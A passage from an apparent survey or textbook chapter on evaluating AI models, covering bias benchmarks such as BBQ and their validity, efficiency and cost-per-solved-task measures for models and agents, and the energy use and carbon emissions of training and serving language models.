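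Accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model's mistakes follow stereotypes. Parrish and colleagues therefore added a bias score. Leaving out "unknown" answers, let b be the share of answers that match the stereotype. Then

bias score, disambiguated = 2b − 1,

bias score, ambiguous = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1).

The score runs from −100%, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 100%, when every answer follows it. The second formula multiplies by the error rate because a stereotyped guess does more harm if the model makes it more often. Here are three invented models, each with 100 ambiguous questions:

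| | "Unknown" | Follows stereotype | Goes against it | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0% |
| Model C | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10% |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but only A's answers lean towards stereotypes. Model C is far more accurate than B but has a worse bias score. A bias score of zero is also ambiguous, because B might be answering at random, or it might be biased against some groups and in favour of others.

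Accuracy is even harder to interpret on disambiguated questions. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which presents a Filipino version of the benchmark, points out that a model may get these questions wrong because its reading comprehension is poor.

In early results, better models were not less biased. Among the models that Parrish and colleagues tested, the share of wrong answers to ambiguous questions that followed a stereotype rose from 56% for the weakest to about 77% for the strongest. HELM found something similar a year later. The three models with the highest BBQ accuracy were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common stereotypes. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate, at 89.5%, and the next model scored 48.4%.

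A model can also get the ambiguous questions right through careful reading alone. In an example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the answer is "not answerable". A model that answers "John" might be relying on a stereotype about men, or it might be bad at noticing missing information. A model that reads well could get full marks and still favour men when it writes references.

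Desai and colleagues tested this explanation with the model rankings from their comparison of 56 benchmarks. For each suspect benchmark they calculated

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with benchmarks of the other concept − average |ρ| with benchmarks of its own concept,

where ρ is the rank correlation between two benchmarks. A positive result means that the benchmark ranks models more like tests of the other concept.

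| Benchmark | Its label | Other concept | Relabelling statistic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |

The result for BBQ held among newer models, where the statistic was 0.18. As a check, the team applied the same test to OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, and found that OR-Bench was clearly closer to its own label than to any capability. The evidence against BBQ accuracy is still indirect, because bias benchmarks agree so poorly with each other that almost any of them might look closer to something else. The evidence also doesn't apply to BBQ's bias score, which the team didn't test.

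Each DecodingTrust-Fair question describes a person's age, sex, race, education and other details, and the model must predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score is the gap between groups in the share of people predicted to earn that much. A smaller gap is better, so the benchmark rewards demographic parity even when the groups' real incomes differ. If 50% of one group and 20% of another really earned more than $50,000, a perfectly accurate model would have a gap of 30 percentage points, while a model that guessed at random would have almost none. Desai and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge of real inequality may therefore get worse scores, which would explain why the benchmark has a strong negative correlation with tests of knowledge. Demographic parity might be the right goal if a bank used the predictions to grant loans, but the task here is to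 identify correctly who earns more than $50,000.

Developers rely on BBQ accuracy, so its weakness matters. Among the recent commercial releases that Desai and colleagues checked, BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Bias tests and realistic use

A flawed benchmark could still be useful if models with better scores treated people more fairly in practice. Lum and colleagues tested this for stereotypes about gender and occupation. They compared results on three short, standard tests with results on three tasks that people might actually give a chatbot. One of the tests asks who "he" is in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The tasks were writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, inventing a typical user of a product, and writing a reading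 exercise for someone learning English.

For the writing tasks, they had each model write at least 30 texts for each of 40 occupations and counted the pronouns in each text to decide whether it was about a man or a woman. Half of the occupations employ mostly men and half mostly women. They then calculated three metrics. If m and f are the shares of an occupation's texts about men and women, and s and a are the shares that match and contradict the occupation's stereotype, then, averaging over occupations,

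neutrality = average of |m − f|,

skew = average of (m − f),

stereotype = average of (s − a).

These metrics can disagree completely about the same stories:

| What a model writes | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every character fits the stereotype | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every character is a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half men and half women in every occupation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The middle-sized Llama model was the least biased on all three short tests, but in the realistic tasks it was the least biased in only two of nine combinations of task and metric. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one in three of nine combinations on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

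The study tested seven old models on one kind of stereotype, so it can't settle the question for current systems, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. But Jung and colleagues (2025) got a compatible result with a different method. They found that models with lower sexism scores on a questionnaire tended to behave worse in a realistic task. The choice of test can also change which model looks best. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods of evaluating bias ranked the same models quite differently.

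Even a realistic test of one use may not show how fair a model is in another. Lum and colleagues found little agreement among bias results from three writing tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still rely on stereotypes when inventing users for a product. They recommend testing each use separately. A company that wants to know whether its recruitment assistant treats applicants fairly will learn more from testing it on sample applications than from a general bias score.

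### When groups should be treated differently

Most fairness tests count any difference between groups as a fault. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often wrong. American law has applied the military draft to men but not to women, and it lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates for some posts. A shop that bans headgear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that ignores group differences will get questions about such cases wrong. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks the paper reviews, 32 reward equal treatment of groups.

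Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks to test whether models know when differences matter. Each has 1,000 questions on which the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 on which it treats them alike. Let A be the number of correct answers to the first 1,000 questions, and W the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second 1,000. The two metrics are

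difference awareness = A / 1,000,

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

Difference awareness and contextual awareness resemble recall and precision, respectively. A model that always answers that the groups are the same scores zero on difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes between them, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness, because half of its distinctions are unwarranted.

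Of the ten models tested, Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o looked the fairest on BBQ and another popular benchmark, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Telling models to avoid bias usually reduced their difference awareness further. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, they answered that neither sex was.

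Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They had ten models decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering the question. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The result gives their explanation some support, but a model can also raise its difference awareness score just by distinguishing between groups more often. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues found that prompting models to notice differences improved difference awareness but reduced contextual awareness.

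Zhang and colleagues used only the four benchmarks whose answers depend on values as well as facts. One question is whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black Americans, more white Americans or neither as college teachers. The answer counted as correct is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented in the job. Someone who opposes affirmative action could accept that they are underrepresented and still answer "neither", which would count as a mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore let users choose the benchmarks whose values they share, and generally advise against averaging the results into one score.

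## Efficiency

Efficiency is a ratio:

efficiency = result / resource.

Evaluators often report the inverse, the resource used per result, such as seconds per image or dollars per solved task. Either way, they have to choose which resource to count, and different people care about different ones.

| Resource | Usual measure | Who might care |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of parameters | An engineer who wants a rough idea of how much memory a model needs |
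| Arithmetic | Operations per answer, or for all of training | A researcher comparing designs that run on different chips |
| Waiting time | Time to first token (how soon an answer starts), or time until it is complete | Someone using a chatbot |
| Machine time | Throughput, the number of answers or tokens per second | A company with millions of users |
| Memory | Peak use while the model runs | A phone maker |
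| Money | Dollars per task | A buyer |
| Training data | Examples needed to reach a given score | A hospital with few labelled scans |
| Human labour | Hours spent labelling data, writing instructions or checking answers | An employer |

Even closely related measures, such as throughput and latency, can differ. If a chip processes 100 images together in one second, its throughput is 100 images per second, but its latency, the time each image takes, is a full second. That delay doesn't matter when sorting an archive overnight, but it is too long for a car's camera.

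Parameter and operation counts are convenient for research because they don't depend on the computer running the model. But *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that operation counts have no universal definition, and *The Framework Tax* (2023) reports that they often fail to predict real speed, partly because only some operations can run at the same time.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

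In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed how much these measures can conflict. They built some image classifiers with many narrow layers and others with fewer, wider ones, and ran them all on the same type of chip.

| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | Time per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 narrow layers | 65 million | 2.98 billion | 0.43 ms | 58.8% |
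| 48 narrow layers | 93 million | 4.43 billion | 0.64 ms | 61.8% |
| 12 wide layers | 102 million | 4.44 billion | 0.35 ms | 58.3% |

The 32-layer network is slightly more accurate than the wide one and needs about a third fewer parameters and operations, so it is more efficient by those measures. But it takes 23% longer per image, because its layers must run one after another, while a chip can do much of the work inside a wide layer in parallel.

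Parameter counts can mislead even more. One design in the study cuts an image into square patches before processing it. With patches 8 pixels wide, the network has 86.5 million parameters and takes 7.17 ms per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million and takes 0.11 ms. The larger network is about 65 times as fast because it processes far fewer patches, though it also represents the image more coarsely.

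Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure, since developers can otherwise pick the one that makes their product look best. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes how the French company Mistral promoted its Mixtral 8x7B model with a chart that used active parameters, the ones a model uses for any one token, to represent cost. On that chart, Mixtral appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

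### Separating the model from its provider

The measured response time of a commercial model depends on the provider's chips, software and traffic as well as on the model itself. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023) found in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* that heavy traffic could double some providers' response times. HELM therefore used two estimates of running time. The denoised runtime keeps the provider's hardware and software but removes delays caused by traffic. The idealized runtime estimates how long each model would take on the same standard hardware and software.

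Running thousands of requests on a standard system would be expensive, so the team used a formula. A language model processes the whole prompt, produces a first token, and then produces the others one at a time:

time = F(p) + (o − 1) × g,

where F(p) is the time needed to process a prompt of p tokens and produce the first output token, o is the number of output tokens, and g is the time for each further token. The team could estimate F and g from a small set of test requests and then calculate the time for any other request. They needed to know a model's architecture but not its trained parameters, since the values of the parameters don't affect the speed.

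Suppose F(p), the time to the first token, is 0.5 seconds and g, the time for each later token, is 0.02 seconds. A 500-token answer starts after half a second and finishes after about 10.5 seconds. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of private reasoning, the user waits about 100 seconds to see a word, even though the model still produces its first token after half a second.

OpenAI's davinci often offered one of the best combinations of speed and accuracy on four language tasks when speed was measured by raw response time, but never when it was measured by idealized runtime. Its speed therefore apparently came from OpenAI's optimisations and not from the model. A customer waiting for an answer should look at raw response time, since the source of the speed doesn't matter to them, but a researcher deciding which design to develop further needs idealized runtime.

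The standard conditions did not give every model the same number of chips. Narayanan and colleagues used the fewest chips that could hold each model, which was one for the smallest models, eight for davinci and 24 for TNLG v2. They also proposed versions of the metric that account for the number of chips. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that HELM could calculate idealized runtimes only for models with a public architecture. This requirement excludes most of today's leading commercial models.

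### The cost of a solved task

A buyer can avoid many of these problems by counting money. But providers charge by the token, and a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. Leaving aside the cost of the prompt, consider two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Output tokens per task | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost per task | 5 cents | 8 cents |
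| Tasks solved | 60% | 70% |
| Cost per solved task | 8.3 cents | 11.4 cents |

The last row is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved. Model B's tokens cost a fifth as much as model A's, but it uses eight times as many, so it costs more to use.

In practice, a model with a lower listed price often costs more to run than one with a higher listed price. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. The model with the lower listed price had the higher total bill in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, cites a later version of the study in which the rate was about one in three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but its total bill was 22% higher.

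Most of the reversals came from private reasoning. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one problem from the AIME mathematics exam, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without charging for reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. The cost ranking also depended on the task. GPT-5.2 cost more than Claude Opus 4.6 on short factual questions ($68.70 against $41.20) but less on the AIME ($6.19 against $9.45).

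Chen and colleagues analysed cost separately from accuracy. Moon combined the two in a small test on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, with these results at the models' default effort settings:

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 (five attempts per problem) | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
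| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

Terra is by far the cheapest per correct answer, but this average doesn't show what each additional correct answer costs. Fable's 30 attempts cost $5.78 more than Terra's and produced two more correct answers, at $2.89 each. The same calculation for models A and B gives 30 cents per extra solved task. For someone who loses only the fee when a model fails, B is the better choice only if a solved task is worth more than 30 cents.

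These figures are uncertain. Two extra answers out of 30 could be luck, and a single attempt by Fable cost $1.99, almost a third of its total. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning tokens could vary by a factor of up to 9.7 across repeats of the same request, so cost estimates need error bars as much as accuracy scores do.

Cost per solved task also leaves out the time people spend dealing with the answers. If someone earning $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each answer from model A or B, that adds $1 per task and brings the cost per solved task to $1.75 for A and $1.54 for B. B becomes cheaper than A once checking costs more than 13 cents a task, or about 16 seconds of that person's time.

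An agent's total token count can be a poor guide to its cost, because the agent rereads its history at every step and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that in one set of coding runs at low reasoning effort, this discounted text made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost. The agent's output made up 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. If evaluators publish the count for each type of token alongside the dollar figure, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

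### Accuracy as a curve over spending

A model's accuracy can depend on how many tokens it uses per problem. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports results for one small model, Qwen-4B, with reasoning switched on and off. It scored 77.1% with reasoning, using an average of 8,728 tokens per answer, and 53.0% without, using 1,943. Reasoning tripled the number of tokens per correct answer, from about 3,700 to 11,300. A full description would be a curve showing the model's accuracy at each number of tokens. Two models' curves can cross, in which case one is more accurate with few tokens and the other with many.

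Retrying a task can raise an agent's costs even further. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy therefore favors those that spend more, and readers can mistake the effect of that spending for better design.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, to compare elaborate agents, which plan and reflect on their mistakes, with a simple strategy. The strategy was to ask GPT-4 for a solution and, if the code failed the example tests, to ask again up to five times with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. One of the elaborate agents, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as the simple strategy.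 Planning and reflection may still help on harder problems, but the HumanEval scores were not good evidence that they did.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) plotted accuracy against cost for nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The study took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. For each benchmark, the team drew a Pareto frontier, a line through the agents that give the best accuracy for the money, and allowed for mixing agents. If a company sends half its tasks to model A and half to model B from the example above, it solves 65% at an average of 6.5 cents. A third model that solves 63% for 6.5 cents would therefore fall below the frontier, even though it is more accurate than A and cheaper than B.

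The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracies differed by only two percentage points. On a science benchmark, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the frontier for seven benchmarks. A cheap model can be on the frontier while failing most of the time, so Gemini 2.0 Flash isn't necessarily a good choice for all seven tasks.

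More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave an equal or lower score. But the high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of much larger limits.

The frontier also moves when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, which would change its position on a dollar chart even if the model stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the team counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars.

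Some results are missing from such charts because the evaluations cost too much. The team did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800, and each repeat run to measure chance variation adds the same amount.

Human effort can sometimes replace computation. On one programming task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent working from the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% at high effort. With ten descriptions of the same task that were more structured, the success rate was 99.6%. This is only one task, and the agent solved most of the study's others nearly every time anyway. Still, a chart of accuracy against computing cost would not include the time someone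 spent writing a better description.

### Unequal resources

The price of an answer doesn't reveal what it cost to build the model. The 2021 survey of foundation models argued that comparisons which ignore this are unfair. If one model had ten times the training data and computation of another, a higher score doesn't show that its designers used a better method. The survey applied the same argument to adaptation. It wanted evaluators to count all the data involved, including any used to choose between methods, and to state how much access to the model a method requires. (GSM8K gave an example earlier, when a verifier lifted a small model above a much larger one.)

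A buyer cares about the finished product, so a company choosing a translation tool gains nothing from learning that the second-best tool was developed on a smaller budget.

Both positions are right, but for different decisions. Suppose method X scores 80% with 100 units of training computation, while method Y scores 76% with 10 units and would score 84% with 100. Someone choosing between the two existing models at the same price should take the one trained with X, but a researcher deciding which method to develop should choose Y, and could discover this only by comparing the methods at equal computation.

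In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues draw the same distinction and conclude that researchers and buyers need different measures of cost. Researchers have good reasons to avoid measuring cost in dollars, since falling prices make old results hard to compare with new ones, and large companies can run the same model more cheaply than small ones. But buyers need to take those price differences into account.

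Fair comparisons are also difficult to arrange, because equalising one resource can unbalance another. Dehghani and colleagues describe a study that matched a new model with the older BERT by number of operations. This meant shrinking BERT to 20 million parameters and six layers, while the new model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Claims that a method needs far less training to perform almost as well as a rival can also be unfair if nobody tried to make the rival train quickly.

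A test designed for researchers can mislead buyers about cost. NovelQA measures how well models answer questions about whole novels. It asks all the questions about a book at once, so a model that reads the entire book has to do so only once. Users are more likely to ask one question at a time, and the model then has to process the book again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues compared reading the entire book with a system that looks up relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. The lookup system cost half as much under NovelQA's conditions, but less than a twentieth as much when questions came one at a time.

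Buyers can't always ignore the cost of adaptation either, because they sometimes pay for it themselves. If adapting a system costs C and each task then costs v, the average cost over N tasks is

C/N + v.

Kapoor and colleagues used an automated search to find shorter prompts for a system that retrieves documents. The shorter prompts cut the cost per task by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks, so a company with only a few hundred tasks would have spent less by keeping the longer prompts.

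## Environmental impact

An evaluator could treat electricity as one more resource in an efficiency ratio. But a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant does far more harm to the climate than one from a dam, and some of a model's effects on the environment have nothing to do with electricity. Environmental impact has at least five parts:

- **Energy use:** the electricity that training and running a model take.
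- **Greenhouse gas emissions:** mostly the gases that power plants release to generate that electricity, counted as the mass of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.
- **Water use:** the water that evaporates when data centres and power plants cool their equipment.
- **Materials:** the mining, manufacturing and waste behind the chips and servers.
- **Effects on demand:** changes in what people do because the model exists, such as using more AI as it gets cheaper.

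Researchers usually report only the first two, and only for training. *OLMo* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, calls this standard practice and lists manufacturing, water, mining and rebound effects among the things it leaves out.

### From electricity to emissions

The basic formula is

emissions = E × PUE × I + M.

E is the electricity the chips use. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and power conversion. I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, in kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (kWh). M is a share of the emissions from manufacturing the equipment.

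If the chips use 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh, each 1,000 kWh) and the PUE is 1.1, the data centre uses 1,100 MWh. That causes 440 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, and 33 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.03 kg. These figures exclude emissions from manufacturing.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, applied the formula without M to OpenAI's GPT-3. Training ran on 10,000 chips for 14.8 days, and each chip, with its share of the rest of the server, drew an average of 330 watts. With a PUE of 1.1, they estimated that training used 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, at the American average of 0.429 kg per kWh.

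The carbon intensity of electricity can outweigh a difference in energy use. BLOOM, a language model trained in France, used 433 MWh of energy to train, a third more than the 324 MWh for Meta's OPT. Yet *BLOOM* (2022) gives its emissions as 25 tonnes and OPT's as 70, because French electricity is much cleaner. To compare the models themselves, *LLaMA* (2023) assumed that they had all trained in the same data centre, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 and a carbon intensity of 0.385 kg per kWh. On those assumptions, BLOOM would have emitted more than OPT, at about 183 tonnes compared with about 137.

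Outsiders can easily get wrong where a model was trained. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about the location and electricity used for training.

Companies can also choose between two accounting methods. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Market-based accounting gives a company credit for the clean power it buys. If the company in the first example bought enough wind and solar power to match its 1,100 MWh, its market-based emissions could be close to zero, while its location-based emissions would still be 440 tonnes.

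The argument for the market-based method is that these purchases can pay for new wind and solar farms, as Patterson and colleagues say Google's normally do. However, a data centre may still run on gas at night after its owner has bought solar power for the day. Patterson and colleagues therefore used a stricter version, which credits only clean power bought on the same grid for the same hour. For Google's data centre in Iowa in December 2020, the stricter version lowered the carbon intensity from 0.478 kg per kWh to 0.080. A workload of 1,100 MWh there would have emitted 526 tonnes by the location-based method and 88 by the hourly one. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues also describe the remaining impact of training at Google as zero, because the company had bought enough renewable energy to match all its data centres' electricity use.

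### What counts as part of training

Every such figure depends on a system boundary, the line that fixes which equipment, activities and life stages count. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, calculated how much each part of BLOOM's training contributed:

| Source of emissions | Tonnes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
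| Electricity for the chips while training | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Electricity for keeping servers, network and cooling on | 14.6 | 39.3 |
| Manufacturing | 11.2 | 50.5 |

The total is twice the figure for the chips alone, but it is approximate. The first row assumes that the chips always ran at their maximum rated power, while the second comes from measurements of the idle system. The measured average for the whole system, 200 kilowatts over 118 days, would give about 32 tonnes for the first two rows instead of 39.

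For manufacturing, the team spread the emissions from making each server and chip over the hours it would be in use during six years. Nvidia did not disclose a figure for its chips, so the team used an outside lower-bound estimate of 150 kg per chip. Manufacturing accounts for 11.2 tonnes, or 22% of the total, partly because the electricity was clean. If the electricity had emitted 0.385 kg per kWh, the total would have been about 277 tonnes, and manufacturing would have made up only 4% of it.

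Even the 50.5 tonnes covers only the final training run. According to the BLOOM paper, that run produced about 37% of the emissions from the project's computing, and the rest came from work such as earlier training runs and evaluation.

Misunderstanding what researchers ran can distort an emissions estimate more than the choice of which emissions to count. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that an architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a model, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, where the search was run, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes. The search had tested designs on a small version of the task and scaled up only the best ones, but the published description did not make this obvious, and Strubell and colleagues assumed that every test was full-size. That mistake made their energy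 estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. The efficiency of Google's equipment accounts for the rest of the 88-fold difference in emissions.

Some journalists then reported the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single model, although developers can reuse the result of one search many times. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the design it found saved 48.5 tonnes when Google trained one later model, Meena. Training still does environmental harm, and GPT-3's 552 tonnes is almost twice the mistaken 284-tonne figure.

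Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026) that developers now report less about environmental impact, so outsiders have less information about newer models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimates 15,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for GPT-4. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) uses an energy figure of 7,200 MWh, which would produce about 2,900 tonnes at 0.4 kg per kWh.

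### The energy of one prompt

Developers train a model once, but people may use it billions of times. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured how much electricity Google's Gemini assistant used for a median text prompt in May 2025. They give the result, in watt-hours (Wh), for a narrow boundary and a comprehensive one:

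| | Narrow | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Other processors and memory | not counted | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | not counted | 0.02 |
| Data-centre overhead | not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The boundary explains only part of the gap. The narrow figure also comes from the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, so the chips use less energy in that column. Both figures exclude training, the network outside Google and the user's device.

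Under the comprehensive boundary, the median prompt causes 0.03 grams of emissions, including a share of manufacturing. This estimate uses Google's market-based intensity for 2024, which was 94 grams per kWh after accounting for clean-power purchases. With the location-based intensity of 345 grams per kWh, the prompt's emissions would be about 0.09 grams.

Google gives the water use as 0.26 millilitres, which covers cooling at the data centre. Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, more than 170 times as much. But Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which aims to count every stage from raw materials to disposal, so the comparison can't show how much less water Gemini uses. Saving water can also increase energy use, because Google often cools with water to reduce its electricity overhead.

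Google's result rests on its own internal records, but other estimates are similar. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, simulated ordinary queries to models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the queries took between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. (The team works at Microsoft, which also sells AI services.)

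Older estimates of around 3 Wh per query assumed conditions unlike those in a busy data centre, where chips process many requests together and so use much less energy on each. Oviedo and colleagues compared three measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, adjusting for differences in hardware and numerical precision where they could. The two measurements taken with requests processed together gave 0.04 and 0.05 Wh per query, while the one taken with requests processed one at a time gave 1.01 Wh.

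### Short answers and long reasoning

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by 46 models on seven kinds of task, counting only the main AI chips. An answer in ordinary conversation took an average of 184 joules (0.05 Wh), while an answer to a problem that the model reasoned about took 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), 25 times as much.

A reasoning answer from Qwen 3 32B, for example, took about 23 times as much energy as a conversational one, because it was 11 times as long and each token took 2.1 times as much energy. Each token took more energy because long answers fill up a chip's memory, leaving room for fewer requests at a time.

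These comparisons change both the questions and how the model answers them. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) kept the questions the same and switched reasoning on and off in 44 comparisons. With reasoning on, models used 3.7 times as much energy on average and scored a median of 4.5 points higher, though scores fell in eight comparisons. A limit on answer length may explain some of those losses, because it cut off 17% of answers with reasoning and 3% without.

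The factor of 3.7 is therefore the better guide for someone deciding whether to switch on reasoning for benchmark questions like these, while the factor of 25 is closer to the change when people move from chatting to solving hard problems.

Yang and Armour also found large differences in energy use between models that performed about equally well. In the most extreme case, one model used 27 times as much energy as another that scored at least as high. Counting tokens was a poor substitute for measuring energy, since it put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. Changing the hardware greatly affected how much energy the models used but hardly affected their ranking. An evaluator could therefore rank models by energy use on one type of machine, but would have to measure again to learn how much energy they use on another.

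### What a median prompt leaves out

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort the mean. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and used the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model that averages 0.24 Wh, and 40% go to a reasoning model that averages 4 Wh. This method gives a median of 0.24 Wh, but total electricity use depends on the mean, which is 1.74 Wh.

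Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh, each 1,000 MWh). This is more than the 0.31 GWh implied by their median of 0.31 Wh per query, because long answers raise the mean and a data centre also uses energy for networking and spare machines. If a tenth of the queries called for long reasoning, with a median of 3.91 Wh, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh, and that tenth would account for more than 60% of it.

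The median energy use of a text prompt also excludes video generation. Chung and colleagues found that generating one video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, or 7 to 322 Wh. The highest figure is more than 1,000 times Google's median for text, even though it includes only the energy used by the chips.

Agents are harder to measure because one request can set off many calls to a model. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather examined records of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over eight weeks in 2026. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that they used 170 kWh of electricity, or about 150 Wh per prompt, which is roughly 600 times as much as a median chat prompt uses.

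This estimate is uncertain because Anthropic publishes no energy figures for its models. About 96% of the tokens were earlier text that the agent was rereading, and Hausfather had to guess how much less energy these take than new ones. Different assumptions gave totals from 70 to 330 kWh. He is also a heavy user. His median session took about 600 Wh, while *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimated 41 Wh for a median session. A prompt can start anything from a one-line answer to hours of work, so energy per prompt means little without a description of the task.

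The median also excludes training, but for a popular model the number of prompts may be the larger omission. *The environmental impact of ICT* multiplies 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day by 0.3 Wh to get 750 MWh. At that rate, queries would use as much energy in about ten days as the 7,200 MWh it gives for training GPT-4. If training instead took 37,500 MWh, which would produce 15,000 tonnes of emissions at 0.4 kg per kWh, queries would match it in 50 days.

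### Whether savings per prompt reduce the total

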